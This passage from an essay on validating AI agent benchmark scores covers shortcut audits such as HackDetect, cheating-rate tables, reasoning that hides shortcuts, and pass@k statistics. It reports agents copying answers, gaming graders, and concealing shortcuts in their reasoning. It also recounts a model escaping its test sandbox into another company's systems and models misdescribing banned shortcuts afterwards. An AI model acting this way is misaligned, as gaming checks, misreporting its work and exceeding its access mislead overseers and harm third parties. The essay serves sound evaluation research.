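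| Link | What the auditor has to establish | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Something within the agent's reach could raise the score without the target skill | The task description and the environment, such as a readable answer file |
| Use | The agent took advantage of it | A specific action in the run log and its effect on the submitted work |
| Undeserved credit | The grader rewarded the result | The grader's record of points for the affected work |

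For each run, HackDetect stores the benchmark's description, the run log, the submitted work, the grader's record and any available comparison score. A broad filter first picks out events that might matter, such as reading a private file, without labelling them. A language model then judges the events one at a time. It can open passages of the stored records, but it cannot run code or regrade the work. Finally, a program rejects any judgement that cites an event, file or line that doesn't exist.

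The run that reproduced a published sorting network, described earlier, had all three links. In another AutoLab task, the agent had to write a fast way to join two database tables. The harness had left the expected number of matches where the agent could read it, but the agent never looked and wrote a genuine join. The pass is therefore valid, although the task still needs to be fixed. HackDetect also clears an agent that reads a hidden file if nothing from the file ends up in the submission.

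An agent can get undeserved credit without taking a shortcut. In WildClawBench, a benchmark of long everyday tasks, an agent had to summarise a book chapter. It read the chapter and stopped without writing anything, and the grader gave it full marks. HackDetect counts this as a misleading score although the "use" link is missing, because the fault lies entirely in the grader.

Shao and colleagues group exposures into five sources: publicly available answers, hidden files or settings that the agent can read, predictable patterns in generated data, feedback that reveals the answer, and faults in the grading. The database case belongs with the predictable patterns, which are among the hardest to notice because the submitted code can look legitimate. In one test the team built, a benchmark timed a program on inputs it had already processed during a warm-up. A program that saved its earlier results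 finished almost instantly. Saving results is normally good practice, so a reviewer would see the problem only by asking what the timer was supposed to measure.

The exposed solutions may even be outside the test environment. Krentsel and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out onto the internet and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's reference solutions. The evaluators had assumed that the environment was isolated, and auditing only the files inside it would have relied on the same assumption.

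### What the audit of 2,385 runs found

Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks. They report two high rates, which measure different things: 67.0% for Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of scientific research problems, and 66.7% for AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks.

The Frontier Science figure covers only passing runs. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 made 960 attempts between them and passed 494. In 331 of the passes, HackDetect found a misleading score, usually because the agent had located the paper the question was based on and copied its solution. The share of passes with misleading scores was similar for the two models, at 65.0% and 69.7%. If those 331 passes counted as failures, the combined pass rate would fall from 51% to 17%.

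The AutoLab figure of 66.7% is the share of tasks with an exposure (24 of 36), whether or not the agent used it. The 24 include the table join and a sorting task that repeated the same input in every timed trial, though the agent wrote a genuine sorting program for the latter. The figure therefore shows how badly AutoLab needed repair and can't be read as a rate of cheating.

The rates on the other benchmarks were much lower. The highest was 21.7%, on SWE-bench Verified, and five sets of runs had no positive cases. The researchers had chosen the runs from SWE-bench Verified and four other benchmarks because they already looked suspicious, so those rates probably overstate how common the problem is. The rates vary too much for an evaluator to take a typical one from the literature and subtract it from a score.

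### How reliable is the judge?

The judging model, GPT-5.5 by default, made some errors. To measure them, Shao and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 53 Frontier Science runs. People had classed 38 of these as copied from a source, 12 as genuine derivations, and three as answers recalled without tools. The judge flagged 29 of the 38 copied solutions and two of the 12 genuine ones. So 94% of its flags were right (precision), and it caught 76% of the copied solutions (recall).

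The missed cases suggest that the true share of copied solutions was higher than the audit reported. The two false alarms matter more for benchmarks where shortcuts are rare. Two in 12 is a false-alarm rate of 17%, though the sample is so small that the true rate is very uncertain. If only 50 of 1,000 passes used a shortcut, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 38 of those 50 and about 158 honest passes, so about four in five flags would be wrong.

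HackDetect evidently does better elsewhere, since it flagged none of the 820 runs in the five sets without positive cases. It also matched all 21 human labels on runs from MLS-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. This match is weaker evidence if those labels came from the same 139 MLS-Bench runs in which the audit found nothing, because a judge that never flagged anything would have matched them too. It makes sense for evaluators to hand-label a sample of runs from their own benchmark, including passes that the judge cleared.

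The judge compares each run with a description of what the task was meant to test, so even a more accurate judge would still be limited by gaps in that description. Krentsel and colleagues point out that adding more reviewers doesn't help if they all work from the same incomplete description. In the database case, the requirements didn't include keeping arbitrary values, so a reviewer needed some common sense about databases to see that anything was wrong.

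### How much a shortcut raises the score

HackDetect measures the effect of a shortcut with a gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

The gap G is S_exploit − S_intended, where S_exploit is the score obtained through the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task with the shortcut ablated. If an agent scores 0.9 with a readable answer file and 0.3 after the evaluator removes the file, G is 0.6. A gap near zero would mean that the agent could have done the work without the shortcut.

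Shao and colleagues report gaps of 0.45 to 1.00, but the range rests on only five comparisons:

| Case | Gap G | Where the comparison came from |
|---|---|---|
| Empty chapter summary, WildClawBench | 1.00 | Regrading after a check that the submission was valid |
| Grading loophole, EdgeBench | 0.859 | Scores published by the benchmark's makers |
| Answers inferred from error feedback, EdgeBench | 0.835 | Scores published by the benchmark's makers |
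| Causes listed before their effects, MLS-Bench | 0.621 | A test that Shao and colleagues constructed |
| Copied solutions, Frontier Science | 0.447 | Runs on the same tasks that did not use the source |

Only the last of these compares runs in which an audited agent took a shortcut on its own with runs in which it did not. In the first, the agent took no shortcut, and the middle three came from another team's reports or from a deliberate probe. The Frontier Science figure is also the smallest. Runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. This seems to compare runs that happened to find and use the paper with runs that did not, and the second group may also have scored lower for other reasons. Rerunning every task with the source blocked would give a cleaner comparison.

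The gaps show that a shortcut can account for most of a score. They don't give any benchmark's average inflation, because the researchers could calculate G only where a suitable comparison already existed.

### Planted shortcuts and cheating rates

Evaluators can avoid some of the uncertainty about judges by planting the shortcut themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable shortcuts to a well-known set of command-line tasks, so a program can automatically flag any agent that takes one. Such a test measures only the shortcuts somebody thought to plant, so it would miss one like that in the Jitskit study, which the researchers did not anticipate.

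*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching agents that write the expected outputs into their programs or edit the test files: hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and language-model judges. The judges were highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little.

How much checking an evaluation needs depends partly on the model. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines results from the tracker with those in InternetUA's news report *Агенти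 OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% is probably noise, but the difference between 1% and 60% is not. If two models at opposite ends of this table had the same pass rate on another benchmark, it would be unwise to call them equally capable before reading the runs they passed.

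However, the rates can't be used to correct other scores, because Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than taking a shortcut to a pass. Faisal's example is an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent with a low rate here can also still copy an answer that a poorly built harness exposes.

### Positive evidence that the agent used the skill

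Even if an auditor finds no shortcut, the agent may have passed without the target skill, by guessing or by using a method the auditor did not recognise. An evaluator can also look in the run log for direct evidence of the skill.

*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) presents a way to do this for the written instruction packages that SkillsBench tests. It turns each package into statements of the form "when X happens, the agent shall do Y". For example, when adding calculated values to a spreadsheet, the agent shall use Excel formulas. A language model proposes the statements, and people correct them and discard any that can't be checked from a run log.

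A judge then gives each statement one of three labels for each run. If the agent never adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, the statement is "not covered". If it adds them with formulas, the label is "pass", and if it works them out elsewhere and pastes in the numbers, the label is "fail". An agent's final claim that it followed the instructions doesn't count. Coverage is the share of statements that the run put to the test:

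coverage = (statements labelled pass or fail)/(all statements)

Across five combinations of model and scaffold on SkillsBench, average coverage was between 38.66% and 45.51%. More than half of the documented behaviours did not occur, even though the packages were available. In sampled cases, the judge agreed with people 88.58% of the time on whether a statement was covered and 81.89% of the time on the exact label, so individual labels need more caution than the averages.

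A pass with low coverage can still be valid, because a task may need only part of a package. A task about extracting text from a PDF, for example, doesn't require the instructions for merging files. But passing that task is evidence about text extraction, not about the whole package.

The "fail" labels may help explain failures. Tan and colleagues took failed tasks in which the agent had ignored an instruction, emphasised that instruction in the package without adding anything new, and reran the tasks three times. On average, 16.0% of the failed tasks then passed. Some failed tasks will pass on a rerun even without the change, so the fair comparison is with three reruns on the original package.

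A "pass" label shows that the agent behaved as instructed, but not that the instruction made a difference. For example, many models would use formulas in a spreadsheet without being told to. One check is to also label runs made without the package. If the agent's behavior matches an instruction just as often in those runs, a match is no evidence that the agent used the package.

For the invented agent that keeps notes, the statements might be that when a customer agrees to an amount, the agent shall write it down, and that when the customer returns, the agent shall read the notes before issuing a refund. An evaluator could also change the amount in the notes from $37.40 to $37.60 between the two sessions. If the agent refunds $37.60, it is clearly acting on its notes, but if it refunds $37.40, it must have found the amount somewhere else. Acting on the altered notes fails the task, so this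 run belongs in a separate test and not in the score.

### What an agent's reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is the quickest way to learn how an agent passed. It can also reveal things that the actions do not. In another Jitskit run, the agent kept producing new rounds but stopped trying to improve the database after round 22. Liu and colleagues learned why from its written reasoning, where the agent noted that every large change so far had failed and concluded that the existing design should stay.

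But a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it, and training can make this more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who relied on the reasoning alone would have greatly overestimated the model's improvement. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

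If an agent writes in its reasoning that it is copying an answer, that is strong evidence of a shortcut. But outside evaluators usually don't know what penalties a developer applied in training, so they should treat reasoning that mentions no shortcut as only weak evidence of an honest pass, and still check which files the agent opened and where the submitted answer came from. These checks can miss an answer recalled from training, because the agent doesn't need to open anything to recall it.

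Questioning the agent afterwards is no more reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it ran through a set of cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts. When asked later, the models described this as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute relied on an automated monitor that read the full record of reasoning and actions. It tested the monitor on known cases of cheating, but the monitor may still have missed some cases, so the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents its counts as lower bounds.

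### The leftover file in the notes example

In the invented notes benchmark, suppose the harness failed to delete a file listing the correct refunds. The agent could open the file in all 500 runs, which establishes the exposure. The company searches the logs of the 320 passing runs and finds that the agent opened the file in 40 of them. In 15 of the 40, it had already read the same amount in its notes and prepared the refund, so the file did not affect the result. In the other 25, it copied the amount from the file and the grader passed the run, so those passes have all three links.

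Counting them as failures leaves 295 passes in 500 runs, or 59% instead of 64%.

The corrected score is probably a little low, because without the file the agent might have passed some of those 25 runs by using its notes. The company could check by deleting the file and repeating the affected tasks, which would also give it a value for G. Until then, it is safer to report 59%, along with the number of passes removed and the reason. The company should not remove passes just because they look untidy, since an agent can take several wrong steps and still get the amount from its notes.

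The same file may have distorted the ablation. The agent passed 230 of its 500 runs without notes, or 46%, and an agent with no notes has more reason to look for the amount elsewhere. If 50 of those passes came from the file, the score without notes would fall to 36%. Removing the notes would then lower the score by 23 points, from 59% to 36%, instead of the 18 points first measured. A shortcut that inflates both scores can therefore make a skill look less important than it is.

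### When a shortcut is a legitimate solution

Whether a shortcut invalidates a pass depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude from the pass. It would be odd to penalise an agent for efficiency, since people often admire someone who finds an easier way to do a job.

Whether code counts as a hack can depend on the specification, even when the agent's behaviour is the same. On one Jitskit workload, the keys were whole numbers with almost no gaps between them, and the agent used each key directly as the position of its value in a table. This made the database much faster, but it would have returned wrong results for most other kinds of key. Liu and colleagues treat this as a hack if the database is supposed to handle keys in general. If the customer's keys really are gapless whole numbers, they recommend saying so in the specification, which makes the same code a sensible specialisation.

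Similarly, the copied Frontier Science solutions might satisfy someone who wants to know whether an agent with internet access can answer research questions correctly, since it found the right paper. But they are no evidence that the agent can derive the results independently.

Some of HackDetect's verdicts are open to dispute for this reason. In one task, the agent had to write a program to play CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight each other in a computer's memory. The agent found that every match lasted 100 rounds against a single opponent and that its program could keep some memory between rounds. It wrote a program that tried two strategies and settled on the one that was winning. Shao and colleagues count this as misleading because the task was supposed to test the design of one robust fighter. But adapting to an opponent seems like a reasonable way to win under the given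 setup, and if the benchmark's designers wanted something else, they could have said so in the task.

A score can mislead even if the agent broke no rule, as in the database case. UK AISI classes behaviour as cheating when a model goes outside the stated scope of a test or does something the rules forbid. That is the right standard for judging an agent's conduct, but not for deciding whether its score is misleading. HackDetect treats an edit to a forbidden file as misleading only if it raised the score. An agent that breaks a rule without raising its score has still shown the skill, but has also shown that it might be unsafe to deploy.

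In the notes example, passes that came from the leftover file cannot support any reasonable claim, because real customers' refunds will not come with an answer list. The agent will still be able to search old orders in real use, so whether passes that came from that search count depends on the claim. The company should count them if it claims that customers get the right refund, and leave them out if it claims that the agent relies on its notes. It should choose its claim before anyone reads the logs, or it will be tempted to pick the one that gives the better score.

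## Separating luck from ability

A poor darts player who hits the bullseye once hasn't shown that she has the ability to hit it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny used this sort of case in the 1970s to argue that having an ability is different from possibly succeeding. Her one hit proves only that it was possible for her to hit the bullseye, since anything that happens must have been possible.

Kenny also imagined someone choosing from a pack of cards without seeing the faces. That person can pick a card that is red or black, but can't pick a red one or a black one on request. The invented note-keeping agent would be in the same position if its notes listed a customer's old and new refund amounts without dates. It could reliably refund one of the two amounts, but not the current one.

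*Ability and Possibility*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discusses Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. She could enter the right digits by chance, yet in a clear sense she can't open the safe. Schwarz replies that claims about ability have two readings, and that an accidental success is enough only for the weaker one. Evaluators make both kinds of claim, often in the same words.

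The conditional analysis, a well-known theory of ability, holds that someone has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried (*Abilities*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). It correctly implies that the poor darts player lacks the ability, since she would almost certainly miss if she tried again. But a professional would sometimes miss too, so "would" can't mean "would every time".

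Some machine-learning researchers separate ability from luck by setting a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, counts a task as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of solving it within a fixed computing budget is at least δ. This is meant to exclude "lucky guesses". Tasks that the model solves occasionally, but less often than δ, form an unstable middle group. However, δ can be any probability above zero, so someone still has to choose its value.

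A sensible threshold depends on the task. Naming the colour of a hidden card correctly 30% of the time would be a poor result, but a baseball player who gets a hit in 30% of at-bats is very good. A success rate is stronger evidence of ability the further it exceeds the rate expected from guessing. If a guesser would find the right refund one time in a thousand, an agent that finds it 30% of the time almost certainly has some relevant ability, though a customer would not want to depend on it.

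The range of tasks also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the general ability to play tennis, which a trained player keeps when she is miles from any court, from the specific ability she has when she is standing on one with a racquet and ball. A run tests a specific ability, with particular tools and a particular task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability more broadly, as a regular pattern across groups of similar test items. It treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the cause could be unstable output, ambiguous wording or a misread answer. A single pass is likewise an observation, and doesn't by itself show that the agent has the capability.

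### Where luck enters a result

An agent may pass a task on some attempts and fail it on others, so its result depends partly on which attempt the evaluator sees. Running the task several times reduces this kind of luck.

An agent can also get lucky within a run, for example by guessing correctly between two refund amounts. Repetition often exposes this too, because the agent will guess wrong in some later run. But suppose the note-keeping agent always refunds the first amount in its file. On every task where that amount is still correct, it will pass all five runs without checking whether the customer changed it. More runs of the same tasks would only make the evaluator more confident in the agent's ability. Changing the tasks so that the customer revises the amount would expose the habit.

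Luck can also come from selection, when an evaluator runs an agent several times and reports the best result. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 106 long tasks in real business software and gives partial credit for each. Its pass@k is the average of the best score in k runs, whereas the term usually refers to the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Taking the best of three runs instead of one raised scores by roughly 8 percentage points across four models.

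When an agent's scores vary between runs, taking the best of several runs raises its expected score. Suppose an agent scores either 40 or 60 on every task, with equal probability. Its average is 50, but its best of three runs averages 57.5, because the best score is 60 unless all three runs score 40. Shi and colleagues reasonably take the gain they found as a sign of how much the runs vary. It would be a mistake to compare a best-of-three score with another agent's single-run score.

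### pass@k and pass^k

If attempts are independent and each one passes with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, and a pass^3 of 0.3³, or 2.7%. Someone could describe the same agent as usually succeeding or as almost never succeeding, depending on the number they chose.

Evaluators don't know p and have to estimate both quantities from a limited number of runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the standard estimators. If an agent passes c of m runs on a task, then for that task

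pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs, chosen from the evaluator's m runs, that have at least one pass. The second gives the share in which every run passed. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

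Suppose an agent passes three of ten runs. Of the 120 ways to choose three of those ten runs, 35 contain only failures and one contains only passes. The estimates are therefore 85/120 (70.8%) for pass@3 and 1/120 (0.8%) for pass^3. Putting the observed 30% into the simpler formulas would give 65.7% and 2.7%. Those formulas treat 30% as the exact probability, when the true value could be higher or lower. On average, the counting method is correct, while the simpler formulas make pass^k too high and pass@k too low.

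In the invented notes benchmark, suppose that 40 of the 100 tasks pass in all five runs, 20 never pass, and 40 pass in three of the five. This gives the 320 passes in 500 runs. At least one run passed on 80 tasks and every run passed on 40, so pass@5 is 80% and pass^5 is 40%. (Real results would scatter more than this. If each of the 40 uncertain tasks has a true 60% chance per run, all five of its runs would pass about 8% of the time, and the expected pass^5 would be about 43%.)

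A different agent could have the same average with a 64% chance on every task:

| Invented agent | Average pass rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps notes: 40 tasks always pass, 20 never, 40 sometimes | 64% | 80% | 40% |
| Has a 64% chance on every task | 64% | 99% | 11% |

The average alone can't distinguish these two agents, even though one seems to have mastered 40 tasks and the other none.

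Luck also raises the floor of pass@k. A script that guesses among ten plausible refunds passes 10% of single runs but has a pass@5 of 41%. Correcting a pass@5 score for the floor therefore requires the floor agent's pass@5.

### What 60,000 runs showed

In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues published the largest of these studies of repeated runs. They tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding), and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, R2E-Gym and a minimal one that the researchers wrote. Each also ran at two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses its next token. The resulting 12 configurations each attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

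Every configuration therefore had ten benchmark scores, any one of which another team might have published as its only result. The highest and lowest of the ten differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. With R2E-Gym, for example, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9%, but its scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who ran this agent once before and once after a change that had no effect could have seen an improvement of five percentage points.

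Many developers set the temperature to zero to avoid variation between runs, since the model should then always choose the most probable token. DeepSWE-preview's scores in the minimal scaffold still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% at temperature zero. Small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, can change which token is most probable. The environment can also vary between runs.

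Setting the temperature to zero can also change the performance being measured. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, a drop far larger than the noise. Devstral-2 showed no clear difference (63.5% and 63.8%). Evaluators should probably test an agent at the temperature people will use and accept the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues also report that the variation never fell at temperature zero and sometimes rose, but chance could explain their example, in which the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points with ten runs at each temperature.

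The researchers also compared pairs of runs on the same task to find the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold, the median first difference was the 5th token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature zero. Runs generally diverged within the first 1% of their length.

One pair of runs shows how a small difference can grow. Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the model planned to search for the class in one run and to check Django's source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and passed.

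Nearly all pairs of runs separate early, including those that go on to pass or fail together, so early separation doesn't show that early differences usually decide the result. The first difference may be only a choice of words. A better test would restart many runs from the same intermediate step and measure how often they pass. If the pass rate changed sharply after one decision, that decision would be the source of the luck. The study suggests that longer tasks will vary more, which is plausible, but it didn't test tasks of different lengths.

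Scores depended heavily on how repeated attempts were counted. With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had an average pass rate of 34.4%, but it passed 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and only 15.5% on all five (pass^5). It therefore passed fewer than half as many tasks every time as its average pass rate would suggest. Devstral-2 in the minimal scaffold was more consistent, with corresponding scores of 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. Both are open models well behind the strongest ones, and a model that passes nearly every task has less room to vary. But evaluators usually choose benchmarks that are hard for the models they test, and results on those benchmarks will still vary between attempts.

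### Outcome consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), proposes a measure of how often an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If p̂ is the share of runs that pass on a task, the consistency of that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

and outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. A task that always passes scores 1, and so does a task that always fails. A task that passes half the time scores 0. (An early preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, so some copies of the paper give a different version.)

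In the notes benchmark, the 60 tasks with the same result every time score 1 each. The 40 uncertain tasks each score (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04, so the average over all 100 is about 0.62. For the agent with a 64% chance of success on every task, the true value is 0.08.

With few runs, the formula exaggerates consistency, because outcomes can match by chance. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would score 0.2 on average over five runs, although its true consistency is 0. The formula also gives high scores to agents that fail reliably. An agent with a 10% chance of passing each task has a true consistency of 0.64, and if it improves to 50%, its consistency falls to 0.

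Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using the 165 general-assistant tasks in the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Outcome consistency was modest for every model, and the newest models did not reliably improve on it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

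The paper combines consistency with robustness (how well an agent copes with faults and rephrased requests) and predictability (how well its stated confidence matches its results) into an overall reliability score. Its main finding is that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

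Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models are less consistent because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but the consistency formula would produce some of this pattern by itself. A weak model that fails most tasks every time scores high on consistency, and a better model that occasionally passes some of them scores lower. A fairer comparison would use models with similar accuracy, or the same model on tasks of similar difficulty.

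The paper considers the objection that agents will become reliable on their own once models are capable enough. It accepts that an agent with perfect accuracy is perfectly consistent, but replies that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. The two 64% agents above are an example. The objection still has some force at high accuracy, because an agent with 90% accuracy can't have a true outcome consistency below 0.64.

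### How many runs are enough

The answer depends on the claim. Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two agents does better on a fixed set of tasks. Let σ be the standard deviation of the benchmark score from one complete run to the next, and let Δ be the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ²

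complete runs of the benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues give figures that match this formula, using the lowest, median and highest σ in their study:

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. A gain of one or two points from a single run of each agent is therefore very weak evidence that one agent is more capable than the other.

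A smaller benchmark usually has a larger σ. In the notes example, only the 40 uncertain tasks vary. If each has a 60% chance of passing, the standard deviation of the total is √(40 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 tasks, or 3.1 percentage points. Detecting a five-point difference between two versions of the agent would take about six complete runs of each, and detecting a two-point difference would take 38.

More runs cannot make up for a small set of tasks if the claim is about tasks in general. With n tasks and K runs of each, the standard error of the average pass rate is

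SE = √(B/n + W/(nK))

where B is the variance in true pass rates between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In the notes example, B is 0.134 and W is 0.096. The standard error is 4.8 points with one run per task and 3.9 with five, and it would still be 3.7 with an unlimited number. Running 200 tasks once each would reduce it to 3.4 points, with fewer than half as many runs as the company used.

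An evaluator needs many runs of a particular task to show that an agent can do it reliably. Showing with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 90% takes 29 runs without a failure, and showing that it is at least 99% takes 299. Passing all five runs on each of 40 notes tasks is therefore weak evidence that the agent is reliable on any one of them, although it is good evidence about the group.

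It makes sense to estimate σ from a small pilot and fix the number of runs before comparing any agents. Adding runs until the preferred agent is ahead is another form of selection.

### AgentLens and the passes it calls lucky

Repeating runs is expensive, so it would be useful to recognise a lucky pass from a single run log. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) attempts something close to this for software repair. It started with 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all in the same scaffold. Only 47 of the tasks had enough passing runs to build a reference, which left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

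The reference for each task combines five passing runs. The method merges steps where runs take equivalent actions, such as searching for the same text with different tools, and the reference branches where the runs differ. Each path through the reference is one known way to solve the task. The method never scores a run against a reference that includes that run. It also uses a set of rules to label each action as exploring the code, changing it, testing the change, or bookkeeping.

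A run's score, from 0 to 100, is the sum of six parts:

- **Coverage (25 points):** how many steps of the closest reference path the run includes.
- **Coherence (25 points):** whether it moves forward from exploring to changing to testing, without backtracking or repeating failed edits.
- **Stages (18 points):** whether it includes every kind of action in the reference.
- **Workflow (12 points):** whether those kinds of action come in a similar order.
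- **Alignment (10 points):** whether the individual steps match the reference in roughly the right order.
- **Outcome (10 points):** whether the run passed.

Sahoo and colleagues call a pass "Ideal" if it scores at least 70, "Solid" from 47 up to 70, and "Lucky" below 47. By this standard, 122 of the 1,136 passes (10.7%) were lucky. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky.

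These labels describe how orderly a run was and how closely it resembled other passes, not how likely the agent was to succeed. Even the cutoff of 47 comes from a pilot study's search for the value that best separated passes from failures on a related score. If the passes are lucky in the ordinary sense, the same model should pass those tasks less often when it tries again. *AgentLens* doesn't test this, and its other results offer mixed evidence.

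The best evidence for the label "lucky" is that disorderly runs fail more often. A version of the score that ignores the outcome ranked a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure 77% of the time, so it is reasonable to suspect that an agent working in a disorderly way is less likely to succeed. The largest lucky group, with 42 passes, also fits the ordinary meaning of the word fairly well, because the agent repeated edits or went round in loops until something worked.

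Several of the other groups of passes don't fit the label "lucky." In 19 passes, the agent made a repair in eight steps or fewer and never tested it. Opus 4.6 produced 17 of these, including six on one scikit-learn task. It averaged only about five runs per task, so these six were probably most or all of its attempts at that task. Finding the right repair six times without testing it may be careless, but it doesn't seem to be luck.

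Another 15 passes used a valid approach that the reference did not contain. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the lucky rate would be 9.4% without these passes. In five more, GPT-4.1 explored at length. In one of these, the tests passed at step 43 and the agent continued for 57 more steps, which was wasteful but did not affect whether its repair was sound.

The remaining 41 were incomplete repairs that passed because the tests were too weak. These passes are failures of outcome validity, and the same incomplete repair would pass every time. The paper describes two passing runs on one task from the Requests library in which the agent never edited the source code. Either the tests pass without a repair or the log analysis missed an edit. Running an agent that does nothing would show which is true. The answer matters because this task accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes.

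Across the 47 tasks, the share of runs that failed on a task had no correlation (0.00) with the average quality of the passes on it. If low-scoring passes were hard to repeat, they would probably be more common on tasks that agents often fail. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test, but it combines eight models and could easily hide a relationship within each one.

A better test could begin with the existing data, which has about five runs for each model and task. For each pass, one could look up how often the same model passed its other runs on that task, then compare these rates for lucky and solid passes. This might be enough for a first answer, and new runs could follow where the result was unclear. Until someone does this, AgentLens is a good way to choose which passes to read, but an evaluator shouldn't subtract its lucky passes from a score.

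### Rare success and reliable success

Researchers disagree about whether to measure an agent's ability by its best performance or its most dependable performance. The choice depends mainly on what happens after a failed attempt.

Even rare success can matter when an evaluation is assessing danger. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a computer system on each attempt. Its pass^3 is only one in a million, but an attacker who can make 300 attempts undetected has a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Likewise, a darts player who hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws lacks the ability in Kenny's sense, but she will probably hit it at least once if she throws a thousand darts.

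For claims about safety, pass@k is the right measure, and k should be the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make, which can be far more than an evaluator can run. If an agent fails all of 100 test runs, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate 100 further attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. A few runs without a success are therefore weak evidence of safety. But pass@k overstates the danger if the first failure raises an alarm, or if the attacker can't tell which attempt worked.

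Deployment usually calls for the opposite emphasis. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion, but a wrong refund from a customer-service agent goes straight to the customer. *Key Findings*, a summary of the project's results on Princeton's website, calls reliability "a hard prerequisite" for work done alone. It also reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model.

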